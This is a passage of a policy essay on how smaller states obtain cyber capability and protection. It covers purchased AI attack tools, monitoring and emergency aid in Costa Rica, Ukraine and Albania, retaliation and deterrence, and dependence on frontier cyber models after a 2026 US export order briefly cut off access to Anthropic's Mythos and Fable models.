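In RUSI's guest commentary *Cyber Campaigning* (2026), Peter Pijpers and Jelle van Haaster give mid-tier states three options for taking part in cyber campaigns: build a full force, join a larger power's campaigns and accept some dependence, or use their own private sector. They focus on the third as a cheaper option and suggest two ways to do it.

One proposal is the cyber letter of marque, named after the licences that once let private ships attack a ruler's enemies. A government would authorise a trusted technology company to carry out particular operations, such as collecting intelligence or disrupting malicious servers, under conditions it sets. The other is a digital *levée en masse*, a term for civilians taking up arms against an invader. Security chiefs at banks, utilities and other important organisations would work with national agencies in peacetime,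 and more closely with the military as tensions rose. They would mostly help with defence, but their knowledge of industrial systems could also help plan attacks.

Pijpers and van Haaster acknowledge that enlisting companies in cyberattacks could leave democracies further behind, because authoritarian governments can more easily force companies to help. They also acknowledge that civilians who join an armed conflict raise serious questions under international law. A company that attacks Russian servers may make its other customers targets too, including any hospitals it protects.

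The proposal suits the Netherlands or South Korea much better than Vanuatu, which would have to hire a foreign company. Even rich countries may find the largest companies unwilling, since members of the industry group behind Tan's article have committed to a principle of "no offense". But the security chiefs' network would be useful almost anywhere, and it doesn't require a country to attack anyone.

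### Building or buying

Building a cyber force used to take many years because people learned the work on the job, and an older article in War on the Rocks says nobody had found a substitute for that training. AI can shorten the delay for the technical work, but much less for the rest of the work.

A government that wants attack capability quickly may prefer to buy it. Companies already sell AI-enabled attack tools, although they and their customers rarely publish the terms. *Forbes* reported in November 2025 that Twenty, an American start-up, had a contract with US Cyber Command worth up to $12.6 million. The full amount would pay for the hypothetical small unit with AI for more than five years. A superpower's contract is a poor guide to what a smaller country would pay, but it suggests that buying may save more time than money.

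The routes also differ in how much capability a government keeps if its partner withdraws. The entries below are judgements about a typical case.

| Route | Speed | Who knows the targets | What remains if the partner withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a unit around an open-weight model | Slow | The government | Nearly everything, though the model ages |
| Commission domestic companies | Moderate | The government and the company | Skills that stay in the country |
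| Join an ally's campaigns | Depends on the ally | The ally, which may also choose them | Experience and some methods |
| Buy an AI attack service | Fast | Often the vendor | Stolen data and little else |

A service that runs on the vendor's servers gives the vendor the most power. The vendor may depend on an AI company's model and on an export licence, so the buyer could lose the service over a dispute it has no part in. If the tool runs an open-weight model on the buyer's computers, a skilled buyer could keep using the model to replace exploits as they go out of date. Governments with few specialists therefore have the greatest need to buy and are the most likely to stay reliant on the vendor.

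### What attack forces have done for their owners

North Korea shows that a poor country can build a strong hacking force if it prioritizes the work for long enough. The force also brings in money. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. But having this force hasn't made the country's own networks safe. *Wired* reported that in early 2022 an American hacker, whom North Korean spies had targeted, repeatedly knocked the country's few websites offline by himself. North Korea can tolerate such outages because it depends so little on the internet, which is not true of most smaller countries.

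Israel uses compulsory military service to find talented recruits, and many of them later start or join security companies. Its attack force has supported a large export industry as well as its intelligence work. Even so, attackers tried to interfere with Israeli water systems in April 2020, and foreign officials linked them to Iran.

The Netherlands gained valuable intelligence and standing with its allies from its operation against a Russian hacking group. In 2024, a different Russian group still broke into Dutch police systems and stole contact details for much of the force. Intelligence on one group gives little warning of attacks by another, so the breach doesn't mean the earlier operation failed.

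States cannot easily prove that they have no cyberattack capability, because it can be kept secret. Germany, a partial example of abstention, has a military cyber service but describes its stance as "resolutely defensive" and keeps offensive operations under strict parliamentary control. Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers?*, argues that the slow approval process this requires may weaken deterrence, because adversaries will not expect Germany to retaliate in time. Yet Eisenmann finds that the United States and Britain, which use their forces much more freely, also struggle to deter attacks. German restraint is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that deterrence fails.

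In each of these countries except Germany, the attack force has brought in money, intelligence or influence, but it hasn't kept attackers out. Raieste and colleagues, drawing on Estonia's experience, reject matching an attacker's spending and want more from each unit of defence. Premise 4 is therefore largely true of attack forces, though no longer mainly because smaller countries can't obtain them. A small attack unit may be worth its cost for the warnings it provides, but spending the same money on system administrators would better protect a hospital with unpatched servers.

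## What protection a country can obtain, and from whom

Premise 5 of the argument is that effective protection exists and that a few providers hold it. Whether this is true depends on the kind of protection. A smaller country can seek help finding weak points in systems such as a hospital's unpatched servers, continuous monitoring for intruders, or an emergency team to restore records after an attack. It can also seek safe storage for its data or a stronger state's promise to retaliate. It may pay for this protection, receive it as aid, be promised it by treaty, or get it by siding with the provider.

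### Models that find flaws

Price shouldn't stop most governments from testing their networks with a frontier model. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in the British tests cost $168. At that price, one run a month on each of a government's 50 most important networks would cost about $100,000 a year.

Permission to use the strongest cyber models is harder to get, because Anthropic and OpenAI give access only to approved users. Large customers can negotiate. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model, and Anthropic made the EU an offer after talks, according to Chatham House. A small state negotiating by itself has much less to offer. The restrictions also don't keep out every unapproved user. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

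A ministry can use a model of this kind to find out which of its systems an attacker could enter and how, but somebody still has to install the patches or replace the equipment.

### Continuous monitoring

Companies that sell monitoring include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and many local firms. The company installs a program that reports unusual activity on each of the customer's computers. Analysts review the alerts day and night and can cut an infected machine off from the network. At an illustrative price of $15 a month per computer, a government with 20,000 computers would pay $3.6 million a year, the same as the yearly cost of the hypothetical attack unit before AI.

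A small government has good reason to buy this service. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, and most nights nothing happens. A company can share those people among its customers and use what it learns from an attack on one to protect the rest. But its analysts may not know whether a midnight login is an intruder or a finance official working late. They also can't monitor old machines that can't run the program. The program itself can also fail. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

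The United States offers some governments a temporary version of this service for free. On "hunt forward" missions, military specialists from US Cyber Command search an allied country's networks for intruders at that country's invitation. The host gets the intruders out, and the Americans learn what tools their adversaries are using. The command ran 22 of these missions in 17 countries in 2023. In a similar case, Paraguay and the US embassy there announced in November 2024 that they had identified Chinese state-backed espionage, according to *Costa Rica, US Cybersecurity Collaboration Uncovers Chinese Espionage*, an article in the US military magazine Diálogo Américas.

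A government can ask for one of these teams but can't count on getting one, and an intruder can return after the team leaves. *The Cyber Conundrum*, Iyengar's winter 2026 article in *Foreign Policy*, reports that the command was working under an acting head after President Trump abruptly fired its commander in April 2025. Most of the officials Iyengar interviewed still warned against alarm, partly because working-level cooperation with allies continued.

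### Costa Rica's emergency

Costa Rica shows what an emergency team can do and how long a country can need help. On 17 April 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang reportedly based in Russia, attacked the finance ministry and demanded $20 million. The government had to shut down the computer systems for taxes and customs, and on 8 May it declared a national emergency. On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund and demanded $5 million. Health workers lost access to medical records. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, counts 27 public institutions among the targets. The government refused to pay either gang, and the effects lasted until the end of June.

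The country's chamber of foreign trade put the losses at $125 million in the first 48 hours. The true figure may be lower, because the chamber's own members were losing the money and some of the trade was probably delayed rather than lost. Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain helped restore services. Their help came after most of the damage had begun, as emergency help nearly always does.

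The longer-term aid was much smaller than the estimated loss. In March 2023 the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million, mainly for a national centre to detect and respond to attacks, according to The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023). The money would also pay for training, hardware and software licences, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023). By then another attack had encrypted 12 servers at the transport ministry. In August the US military granted $9.8 million for a second centre, at the security ministry, which was due to be ready by 2026 according to U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023).

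On 27 November 2024, attackers locked the computers of Costa Rica's state oil company, RECOPE, and demanded a ransom. The company kept supplying fuel by working manually. The news site Nearshore Americas reports in *U.S. FALCON Cybersecurity Program Debuts Foreign Aid Strategy in Costa Rica* that a US State Department emergency team called FALCON responded within 36 hours, on its first assignment of this kind. The team stayed for about ten days and helped remotely until mid-December. It removed the intruders, restored data from backups and made the systems harder to attack, at a cost of about $500,000, The Record reports.

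The aid didn't stop attackers from getting into Costa Rican state bodies. The 2024 attack did much less harm than those of 2022, but it hit a different kind of organisation, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the American money. Backups and the ability to work by hand made the biggest visible difference, and neither requires a foreign provider. Costa Rica was still building its defences in March 2026, when the EU and Spain supplied equipment for two laboratories (FIAP, *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union*, 2026).

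### Emergency teams in 2026

FALCON had a $10 million fund, enough for 20 operations like the one in Costa Rica. American help has since become harder to get. According to Iyengar, the Trump administration cut more than $175 million in cybersecurity assistance when it closed the US Agency for International Development, and it split up the State Department bureau that dealt with cyber policy.

The EU has set up a Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, hires in advance and can send to a country after a serious attack. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the money comes from a 2025–2027 work programme that allocates €36 million to incident response and reporting. The EU can convert a company's unused emergency hours into help preparing for attacks.

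In July 2025, Moldova became the first country outside the EU to qualify for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, which first deployed there that September. Ukraine qualified in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Each authorisation lasts at most a year. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) states that, to keep its authorisation, a country must comply with its agreement with the EU, prepare adequately for attacks itself, and be one that the EU's foreign and security policy favours helping. The proposal would renew Moldova's authorisation until July 2027.

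Australia is the main supplier of protection to Pacific states. It pays for the help, but the recipient has to request it. After an attack in November 2022 forced officials in Vanuatu to use paper and private email for weeks, Australian specialists helped rebuild the government's network. A year later Australia announced standing emergency teams for the Pacific, under a cybersecurity strategy that runs until 2030. Australia also helped Tonga in June 2025, when ransomware disabled its health information system.

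All these schemes rely on emergencies being rare and coming one at a time. If one flaw in a common program lets attackers into networks in dozens of countries in the same week, those countries will all need the same few hundred specialists, and the governments that employ them will protect their own networks first. AI makes such simultaneous attacks more likely, though it should also let each specialist handle more cases.

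### Ukraine and data kept abroad

A government can reduce its need for outside help by keeping a working copy of its data somewhere an attacker can't reach. Estonia has done this since the late 2010s in a state-run data centre in Luxembourg. A treaty between the two countries gives the servers protections similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's police can't enter the server room without Estonia's permission.

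Ukraine had to move government data abroad in a hurry. Its law required the state to keep much of its data inside the country until parliament changed the rules on 17 February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices and had helped to move more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) by the end of the year. Microsoft moved government systems to its data centres elsewhere in Europe and passed on warnings about Russian malware. It valued its technology support up to the end of 2023 at more than $400 million. According to Microsoft, one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre, so the copies abroad protected Ukraine against physical attacks as well as hacking.

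Storing data abroad doesn't help an office that can't connect to it. Russia attacked the KA-SAT satellite network just before it invaded Ukraine, as Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* notes, and Ukraine has needed satellite terminals ever since. Moving the data also doesn't stop a thief who has an administrator's password, because the password works wherever the servers are.

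Governments have coordinated their civilian cyber aid to Ukraine through the Tallinn Mechanism since December 2023. Ukraine's government confirms what it needs, and the donors decide what to fund, which has included some of the satellite terminals (Government of the Netherlands, *Tallinn Mechanism*, 2024). By March 2026, the mechanism's 14 member states, including the United States, had committed €302.6 million (Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting*, 2026). That total may be too high because it may include some money twice. The total reported the previous October was €241.7 million, which already included €60.9 million of new money, and the two totals differ by exactly that amount (Government of the Netherlands, *Tallinn Mechanism partners commit to strengthening Ukraine's cyber defences*, 2025).

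Commitments also take time to become working defences. In its first year, the mechanism's project office completed seven projects worth nearly €6 million for recipients such as the border guard and the Chornobyl nuclear plant, according to EU Cyber Direct's *From national initiatives to regional impact* (2026). More than 20 others were under way, and donors were reviewing about 70. Members also deliver help directly, so these projects are only part of what Ukraine received.

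Ukraine's government has kept working through years of attacks, which is strong evidence that outside help can be effective. That help hasn't stopped every attack. In December 2023 Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service, many for days. Ukraine's case is a poor guide to what other countries can expect. It had capable specialists of its own, the donors wanted Russia to fail, and the companies that helped learned about Russian methods that also threatened their other customers. A country attacked by an ordinary ransomware gang can offer nothing comparable, and is unlikely to receive $400 million in free technology.

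### A promise to retaliate

Extended deterrence is a strong state's threat to respond to an attack on a weaker state as it would to an attack on itself. The best-known example is the nuclear umbrella, under which the United States promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The ally doesn't need its own nuclear weapons as long as its enemies believe the promise.

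If the nuclear umbrella works, it is because a nuclear attack would be rare, enormous and easy to trace. Most cyberattacks are common, small and hard to trace. Poland's three national response teams handled more than 110,000 incidents in 2024, or about 300 a day, according to Iyengar. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Costa Rica suffers 110 million attacks a year (Ching, 2025, *Rubio pledges US support for Costa Rica's fight against cyberattacks, drug trafficking*). That would be more than three a second, so nearly all of them must be automated attempts that fail. No ally could retaliate for incidents like these, but each time an ally does nothing, the attacker learns a little more about what that ally will tolerate.

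The attacker's reasoning can be written as a condition. The promise deters an attack only if

*q* × *r* × *L* > *G*

where *q* is the chance that the protector identifies the attacker with enough confidence to act, *r* is the chance that it then chooses to retaliate, *L* is what the retaliation would cost the attacker, and *G* is what the attacker gains. Suppose that closing a small country's customs service is worth $20 million to a hostile government, and that retaliation would cost it $200 million. If *q* is 50% and *r* is 5%, because few leaders would risk a conflict over delayed containers, the expected cost is only $5 million and the attack pays. For an attack that blacked out a capital and killed hundreds of people, *q* might be 90% and *r* 60%. The expected cost would then be $108 million. These numbers are invented, but they show why a promise that prevents the worst attacks can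 have almost no effect on common ones.

NATO's Article 5 has the same limit. It treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each ally must then help, but it need take only "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. NATO's members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger the article, and in 2021 that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. They would decide case by case, and have never published a threshold. Spying and ordinary ransomware would almost certainly fall below it. The members have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It doesn't cover Moldova, Costa Rica or Vanuatu, because they don't belong to NATO.

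### Albania

Albania, a NATO member since 2009, came closer to invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack than any other country is known to have. On 15 July 2022 attackers calling themselves HomeLand Justice encrypted and wiped government computers, and the government had to take down the website through which Albanians obtained most public services. American investigators concluded that Iran was responsible. Iran apparently acted because Albania shelters a few thousand members of the Mujahedin-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group.

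Prime Minister Edi Rama later said the government had considered invoking the article and decided against it. Instead, on 7 September, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later. Microsoft and the FBI had helped with the investigation and recovery, and a team from US Cyber Command spent about three months searching Albanian networks.

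Iran continued its attacks despite these measures. Within days of the break in relations, a second attack hit the Albanian police's border computer system. HomeLand Justice returned in December 2023 and claimed an attack on the parliament. The help with recovery was valuable, but neither NATO membership nor American sanctions deterred an attacker that cared about the issue and had little trade with Albania to lose.

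The investigators found that the attackers had entered about 14 months before the destruction began, through a SharePoint software flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2019. An administrator could have closed this route by installing the patch, and a monitoring service would have had more than a year to notice the intruders.

The Western Balkans still depend on outside help to build basic cyber defences. *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief by the EU's foreign policy research institute, EUISS, describes a regional training centre and a three-year agreement under which ENISA is to strengthen cybersecurity in the region. It also warns that schemes designed for EU members are hard to transfer to countries still waiting to join.

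### What the recipient gives in return

Smaller countries bought very little of the help in these cases. Companies and governments donated most of it, for their own reasons. The table sets out the main ways countries obtained help.

| Route | Example | What the country gives | What it can insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A monitoring contract | Money | What the contract says |
| Aid | The American money for Costa Rica's monitoring centre | Often nothing formal | Very little |
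| Mutual treaty | NATO's Article 5 | A promise to help the others | Help, in a form each ally chooses |
| Alignment | Australia's treaty with Tuvalu | A say over its other security partners | Help in the emergencies the treaty names |

An unusually explicit treaty, in force since 2024, commits Australia to help Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, after a natural disaster, a health emergency or military aggression. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with anyone else, including arrangements on cyber security.

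Alignment is usually less formal. In August 2023, while the United States was paying for its new defences, Costa Rica adopted a rule for its 5G network that excluded suppliers from countries outside the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. China hasn't signed the convention, so the rule in effect barred Huawei. President Rodrigo Chaves said the country was neutral between the United States and China, The Tico Times reported. On a visit in February 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised more cyber support and offered to "punish" officials who favoured Chinese companies. The United States later revoked the visas of three lawmakers and another politician who had opposed the ban, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Congressional President Rodrigo Arias Loses U.S. Visa* (2025).

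There is no public evidence that the United States made its aid conditional on the 5G rule, and Costa Rica may have wanted the rule for its own security. But a Costa Rican legislator who considers voting against Washington's wishes now has a personal reason to hesitate, a drawback that the price of cyber protection would not reflect.

The benefits of alignment are also uncertain. Chatham House warns that choosing a side doesn't guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis, and finds only a weak link between hosting AI infrastructure and being better defended. A government that trades land and electricity for a data centre may gain jobs and tax revenue while its own agencies remain as vulnerable to cyberattack as before.

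### Protectors and racketeers

A provider that can also attack could create the danger it sells protection against. The historical sociologist Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argues that European states grew partly by selling their subjects protection, and that much of this resembled a protection racket. He defines a racketeer as someone who produces a danger and also sells protection against it. He considers a protector legitimate when it supplies needed protection against a danger it doesn't control, especially if it charges no more than its competitors. He regards the difference as a matter of degree.

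Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made much the same charge against Anthropic over Mythos. He compared its marketing to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million to customers the company chooses, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival and soon had a restricted cyber model of its own. The comparison also overstates how much of the danger Anthropic controls, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks and an open-weight model could build exploits within months. Holding Mythos back for ever would therefore have delayed the danger only briefly. The charge is stronger against the leading AI companies as a group, because their competition speeds up both the attacks and the defences they sell.

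Governments are a harder case because many of them break into foreign networks themselves. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful against countries such as China and Iran but didn't know whether the engineers were helping with live operations.

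That doesn't make the United States a racketeer towards Costa Rica, because a racketeer creates a threat and then charges for relief from it. The gangs that attacked Costa Rica were reportedly Russian and would have existed without the NSA, and Washington was giving money away. Still, three facts place a provider that also carries out attacks somewhat closer to racketeering on Tilly's scale.

An ally that offers protection may also keep software flaws secret. If its intelligence agency finds a zero-day in a common mail server, the agency can report it, which protects every ally that uses the server, or save it for spying, which leaves them all exposed. The NSA saved the flaw behind EternalBlue, and the leaked exploit later helped to disrupt hospitals in England, a US ally, though the United States hadn't intended that harm.

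A provider may also spy on the country it protects. Germany learned in 2013 that the NSA had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, although American forces had defended the country for decades. A team that searches a ministry's network for Russian intruders learns how the network is built, and the ministry has only the team's promise not to use that knowledge later. The ministry can limit the risk by choosing which systems the team may enter and having its own staff present.

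Finally, a country's friendship with its protector may make it enemies. Albania took in the Iranian exiles at the request of the United States, which wanted them out of Iraq. The United States then helped defend Albania from an attack that Albania had risked partly by agreeing. Tilly's scheme has no good category for this case, because the attacker was a real enemy and independent of the United States. A government should still consider such risks when deciding whether to accept protection.

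Tilly also explains when a protector can overcharge. He uses the economic historian Frederic Lane's term "tribute" for whatever a protector takes beyond the cost of the protection. Competition among sellers would normally limit tribute, but the competition available to a smaller country varies greatly with the type of protection. Many companies sell monitoring, and several governments and companies provide emergency teams and safe storage. Only a few companies have the newest models, and only a few states can credibly threaten retaliation. Premise 5 is therefore half true. Effective protection exists, especially for noticing intruders and recovering from an attack, but those are the kinds with the most suppliers. The promise of retaliation, which has the fewest suppliers, helped Albania the least.

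## Dependence on a few providers and the withdrawal of access in June 2026

The first half of premise 6 is that the protection on sale is reliable enough to buy. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models, and the company complied the same day. A foreign government ministry that had built its defences around either model would have lost access without warning, however much it had paid.

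### Measuring dependence

Three measures help to compare one kind of dependence on a provider with another:

- Concentration is how few suppliers can do the job.
- Switching cost is the money, time and retraining it takes to move to another supplier.
- Withdrawal speed is how quickly the supply can stop once somebody decides to stop it.

Hosted AI models differ most from older purchases in how quickly the seller can end their use. A country that buys fighter jets can usually fly them for months after the seller stops sending spare parts. A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, so it stops working as soon as the provider closes the account. The entries below are judgements about a typical smaller country.

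| What the country relies on | Suppliers | Effort to switch | How quickly it can lose the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest hosted cyber models | Two or three, all American | Small, if another company approves the customer | Hours |
| Monitoring of its networks | Many, in many countries | Months, to install a new program on every computer | Minutes in practice, months under most contracts |
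| Updates for its main operating system | One | Years, because other programs and staff habits rely on it | Computers keep running but become less safe each month |

Counting suppliers can make a country look safer than it is if one government controls them all. Suppose that two American companies each have a 10% chance of withdrawing from a country in a given year for their own reasons, and that the US government has a 5% chance of ordering both to withdraw. A ministry that uses one company has a 14.5% chance of losing its model. If it uses both, it still has about a 6% chance of losing both models, mostly because of the possible government order, compared with 1% if there were no risk of an order.

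### Hubs and unequal alliances

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a state can exploit this kind of dependence. Most traffic on the world's payment and data networks passes through a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining the hubs that already have the most users. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see every cell. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

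One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries the messages banks use to transfer money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorists' funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU, under American pressure, made it illegal to serve them.

A company that hosts an AI model can produce both effects, because it can close customers' accounts and see what they ask. A government security team's requests may amount to a list of the weakest points in the government's network. The comparison with SWIFT is weaker on timing, because Iranian banks had no real substitute for years, whereas open-weight models have been matching closed ones on cyber skills after about 4 to 7 months. Losing access to a frontier model therefore does the most harm soon after its release, and keeping the power to cut others off depends on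 continuing to release more capable models.

James Morrow, another political scientist, gave one explanation in *Alliances and Asymmetry* (1991) for why a government would accept such a weak position. Morrow assumes that states want both security, the ability to keep what they have, and autonomy, the freedom to pursue changes they want. In an unequal alliance, the stronger state provides security and the weaker one gives up autonomy in return, for example by hosting a military base. Morrow found that unequal alliances between 1815 and 1965 tended to last longer than alliances of equals, because each side got something it couldn't easily get elsewhere. Australia's treaty with Tuvalu is a bargain of this kind.

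In the alliances Morrow describes, the weaker state gives up some autonomy in exchange for security, and the stronger state would also lose something by walking away. Access to a frontier model gives a smaller country only part of that bargain. A ministry that relies on Claude gives up some autonomy, because Washington can now hurt it by interrupting the service. But the ministry gets its security from a company, and the US government has promised nothing in return.

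### Who had access before the order

Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose launch partners were American. OpenAI usually releases its models widely, but Leicht notes that it also limited its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected users through an initiative called Daybreak.

Singapore's government had no direct access to Mythos, so it couldn't run its own tests. In its reply to parliament on 5 May, the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said it relied on published evaluations, threat reports and partners that did have access. It knew of no local bank with direct access. The ministry also said that GPT-5.5 had comparable capabilities and was more widely available, which suggests that lacking access to one company's model mattered less than the publicity implied.

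Anthropic extended the programme to more countries on 2 June. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 14 of them, all friendly to the United States and most of them rich. The list includes Australia but not Singapore. Australia's signals intelligence agency told Information Age that both the government and private companies would take part. The EU negotiated access to the next model, Mythos 5, for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

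Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting members by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but hardly any organisation in a small state could meet that standard. Vanuatu could benefit only if a member found flaws in software that Vanuatu also used.

### The order of 12 June

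Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using both models. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

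A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined its legal basis. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

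Older models kept working. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, could still use Mythos Preview, but that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. A country's official agency could likewise end up with less access than a private American company.

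Allied governments and experts objected quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### How access returned

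The government restored access in stages, starting with US institutions. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, so a customer that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI might still have been waiting for access.

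Accounts differ on several dates. The Council on Foreign Relations dates the order to 13 June, and the German Marshall Fund dates the partial return of Mythos 5 to 30 June. The table takes its dates from Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's statements, chiefly *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | The public (Fable 5) and a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
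| 12 June | The US government issued its order | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick allowed some use of Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on both models | The same US institutions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | The public worldwide (Fable 5) and US institutions (Mythos 5) |

After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about when Mythos 5 could go to Glasswing's foreign members and the remaining American ones, and its statement gave no date. Headlines announcing the end of the ban were therefore correct about Fable 5 but premature for foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

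The approved American institutions went without Mythos 5 for 14 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19. The immediate harm was probably small, because both models had been available for only three days, too short a time for anyone to rely on them much. A similar interruption would matter more in the middle of a long project. In the earlier illustration, a ministry that installed patches within two weeks had a 31-day head start over attackers with open-weight models. If its supplier's search for flaws stopped for 19 days, the head start would shrink to 12 days.

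NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected Washington's control over allies' access to AI models to dominate private conversations but hardly appear on the official agenda. NATO's commitment to help members after an armed attack does not give them a right to use those models.

On the first day of the summit, Singapore's MDDI (2026) predicted in a written reply to a member of parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier models. It said these models were useful for cybersecurity and advanced research, but that these uses made up a small share of the country's demand for AI. The ministry planned to work with several providers and make the most of the models it could still get.

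### The terms in December 2026

Foreign governments can now apply for more access than they could in June. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access on 6 October, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives the current terms, lists no limit by country.

| Level | What approved users may do | Users | Who decides, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
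| Defense Access | Monitor networks, respond to attacks and check vulnerabilities | No default limit | Anthropic, with a target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Carry out authorised test attacks and develop exploits | Up to 75 | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks that it is currently missing |
| Specialized Access | Test critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Up to 25 | Anthropic with the US government, with no target |

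A government team can apply for any of these levels, but the US government helps review every application for the highest one. A country that wants the fullest tests of its electricity grid must therefore describe the work to Anthropic and, in effect, to the US government.

The ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A national cyber agency that wanted to test hospitals and town councils would probably need separate approval for each service it offered them, or they would have to apply themselves. Applicants also have to meet security standards. From 15 December even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant logins, and the higher levels already require background checks and controls on outgoing traffic. These rules reduce the risk of stolen access, but they exclude some of the organisations that most need help.

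By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days to look for misuse. A customer may get an exemption, and the company is preparing a system that would store the data on the customer's side. Until then, a ministry that asks the model to find vulnerabilities in its network usually leaves a record with an American company, which American law can compel to hand over data. The panopticon effect is therefore a greater danger here than in most software purchases.

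Price has become a smaller obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, 68% less than Mythos Preview cost in the spring. Leicht predicted that the best models would keep getting more expensive. These prices suggest that Anthropic's cyber models have not, though a newer model may use more tokens for the same task.

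A small country may find it easiest to use Mythos through another company's security product, without dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes work with security companies to build the model into their products. A user of such a product receives a suggested patch or an alert and can't ask the model for an exploit. This suits an agency with few specialists, but the product would still stop working if the US government barred foreigners from using the model.

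Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced on 30 November that approved American public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate for the government. Foreign governments have better access than in June, but the United States still has a say over the most sensitive uses and can block the others.

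### A warning without the details

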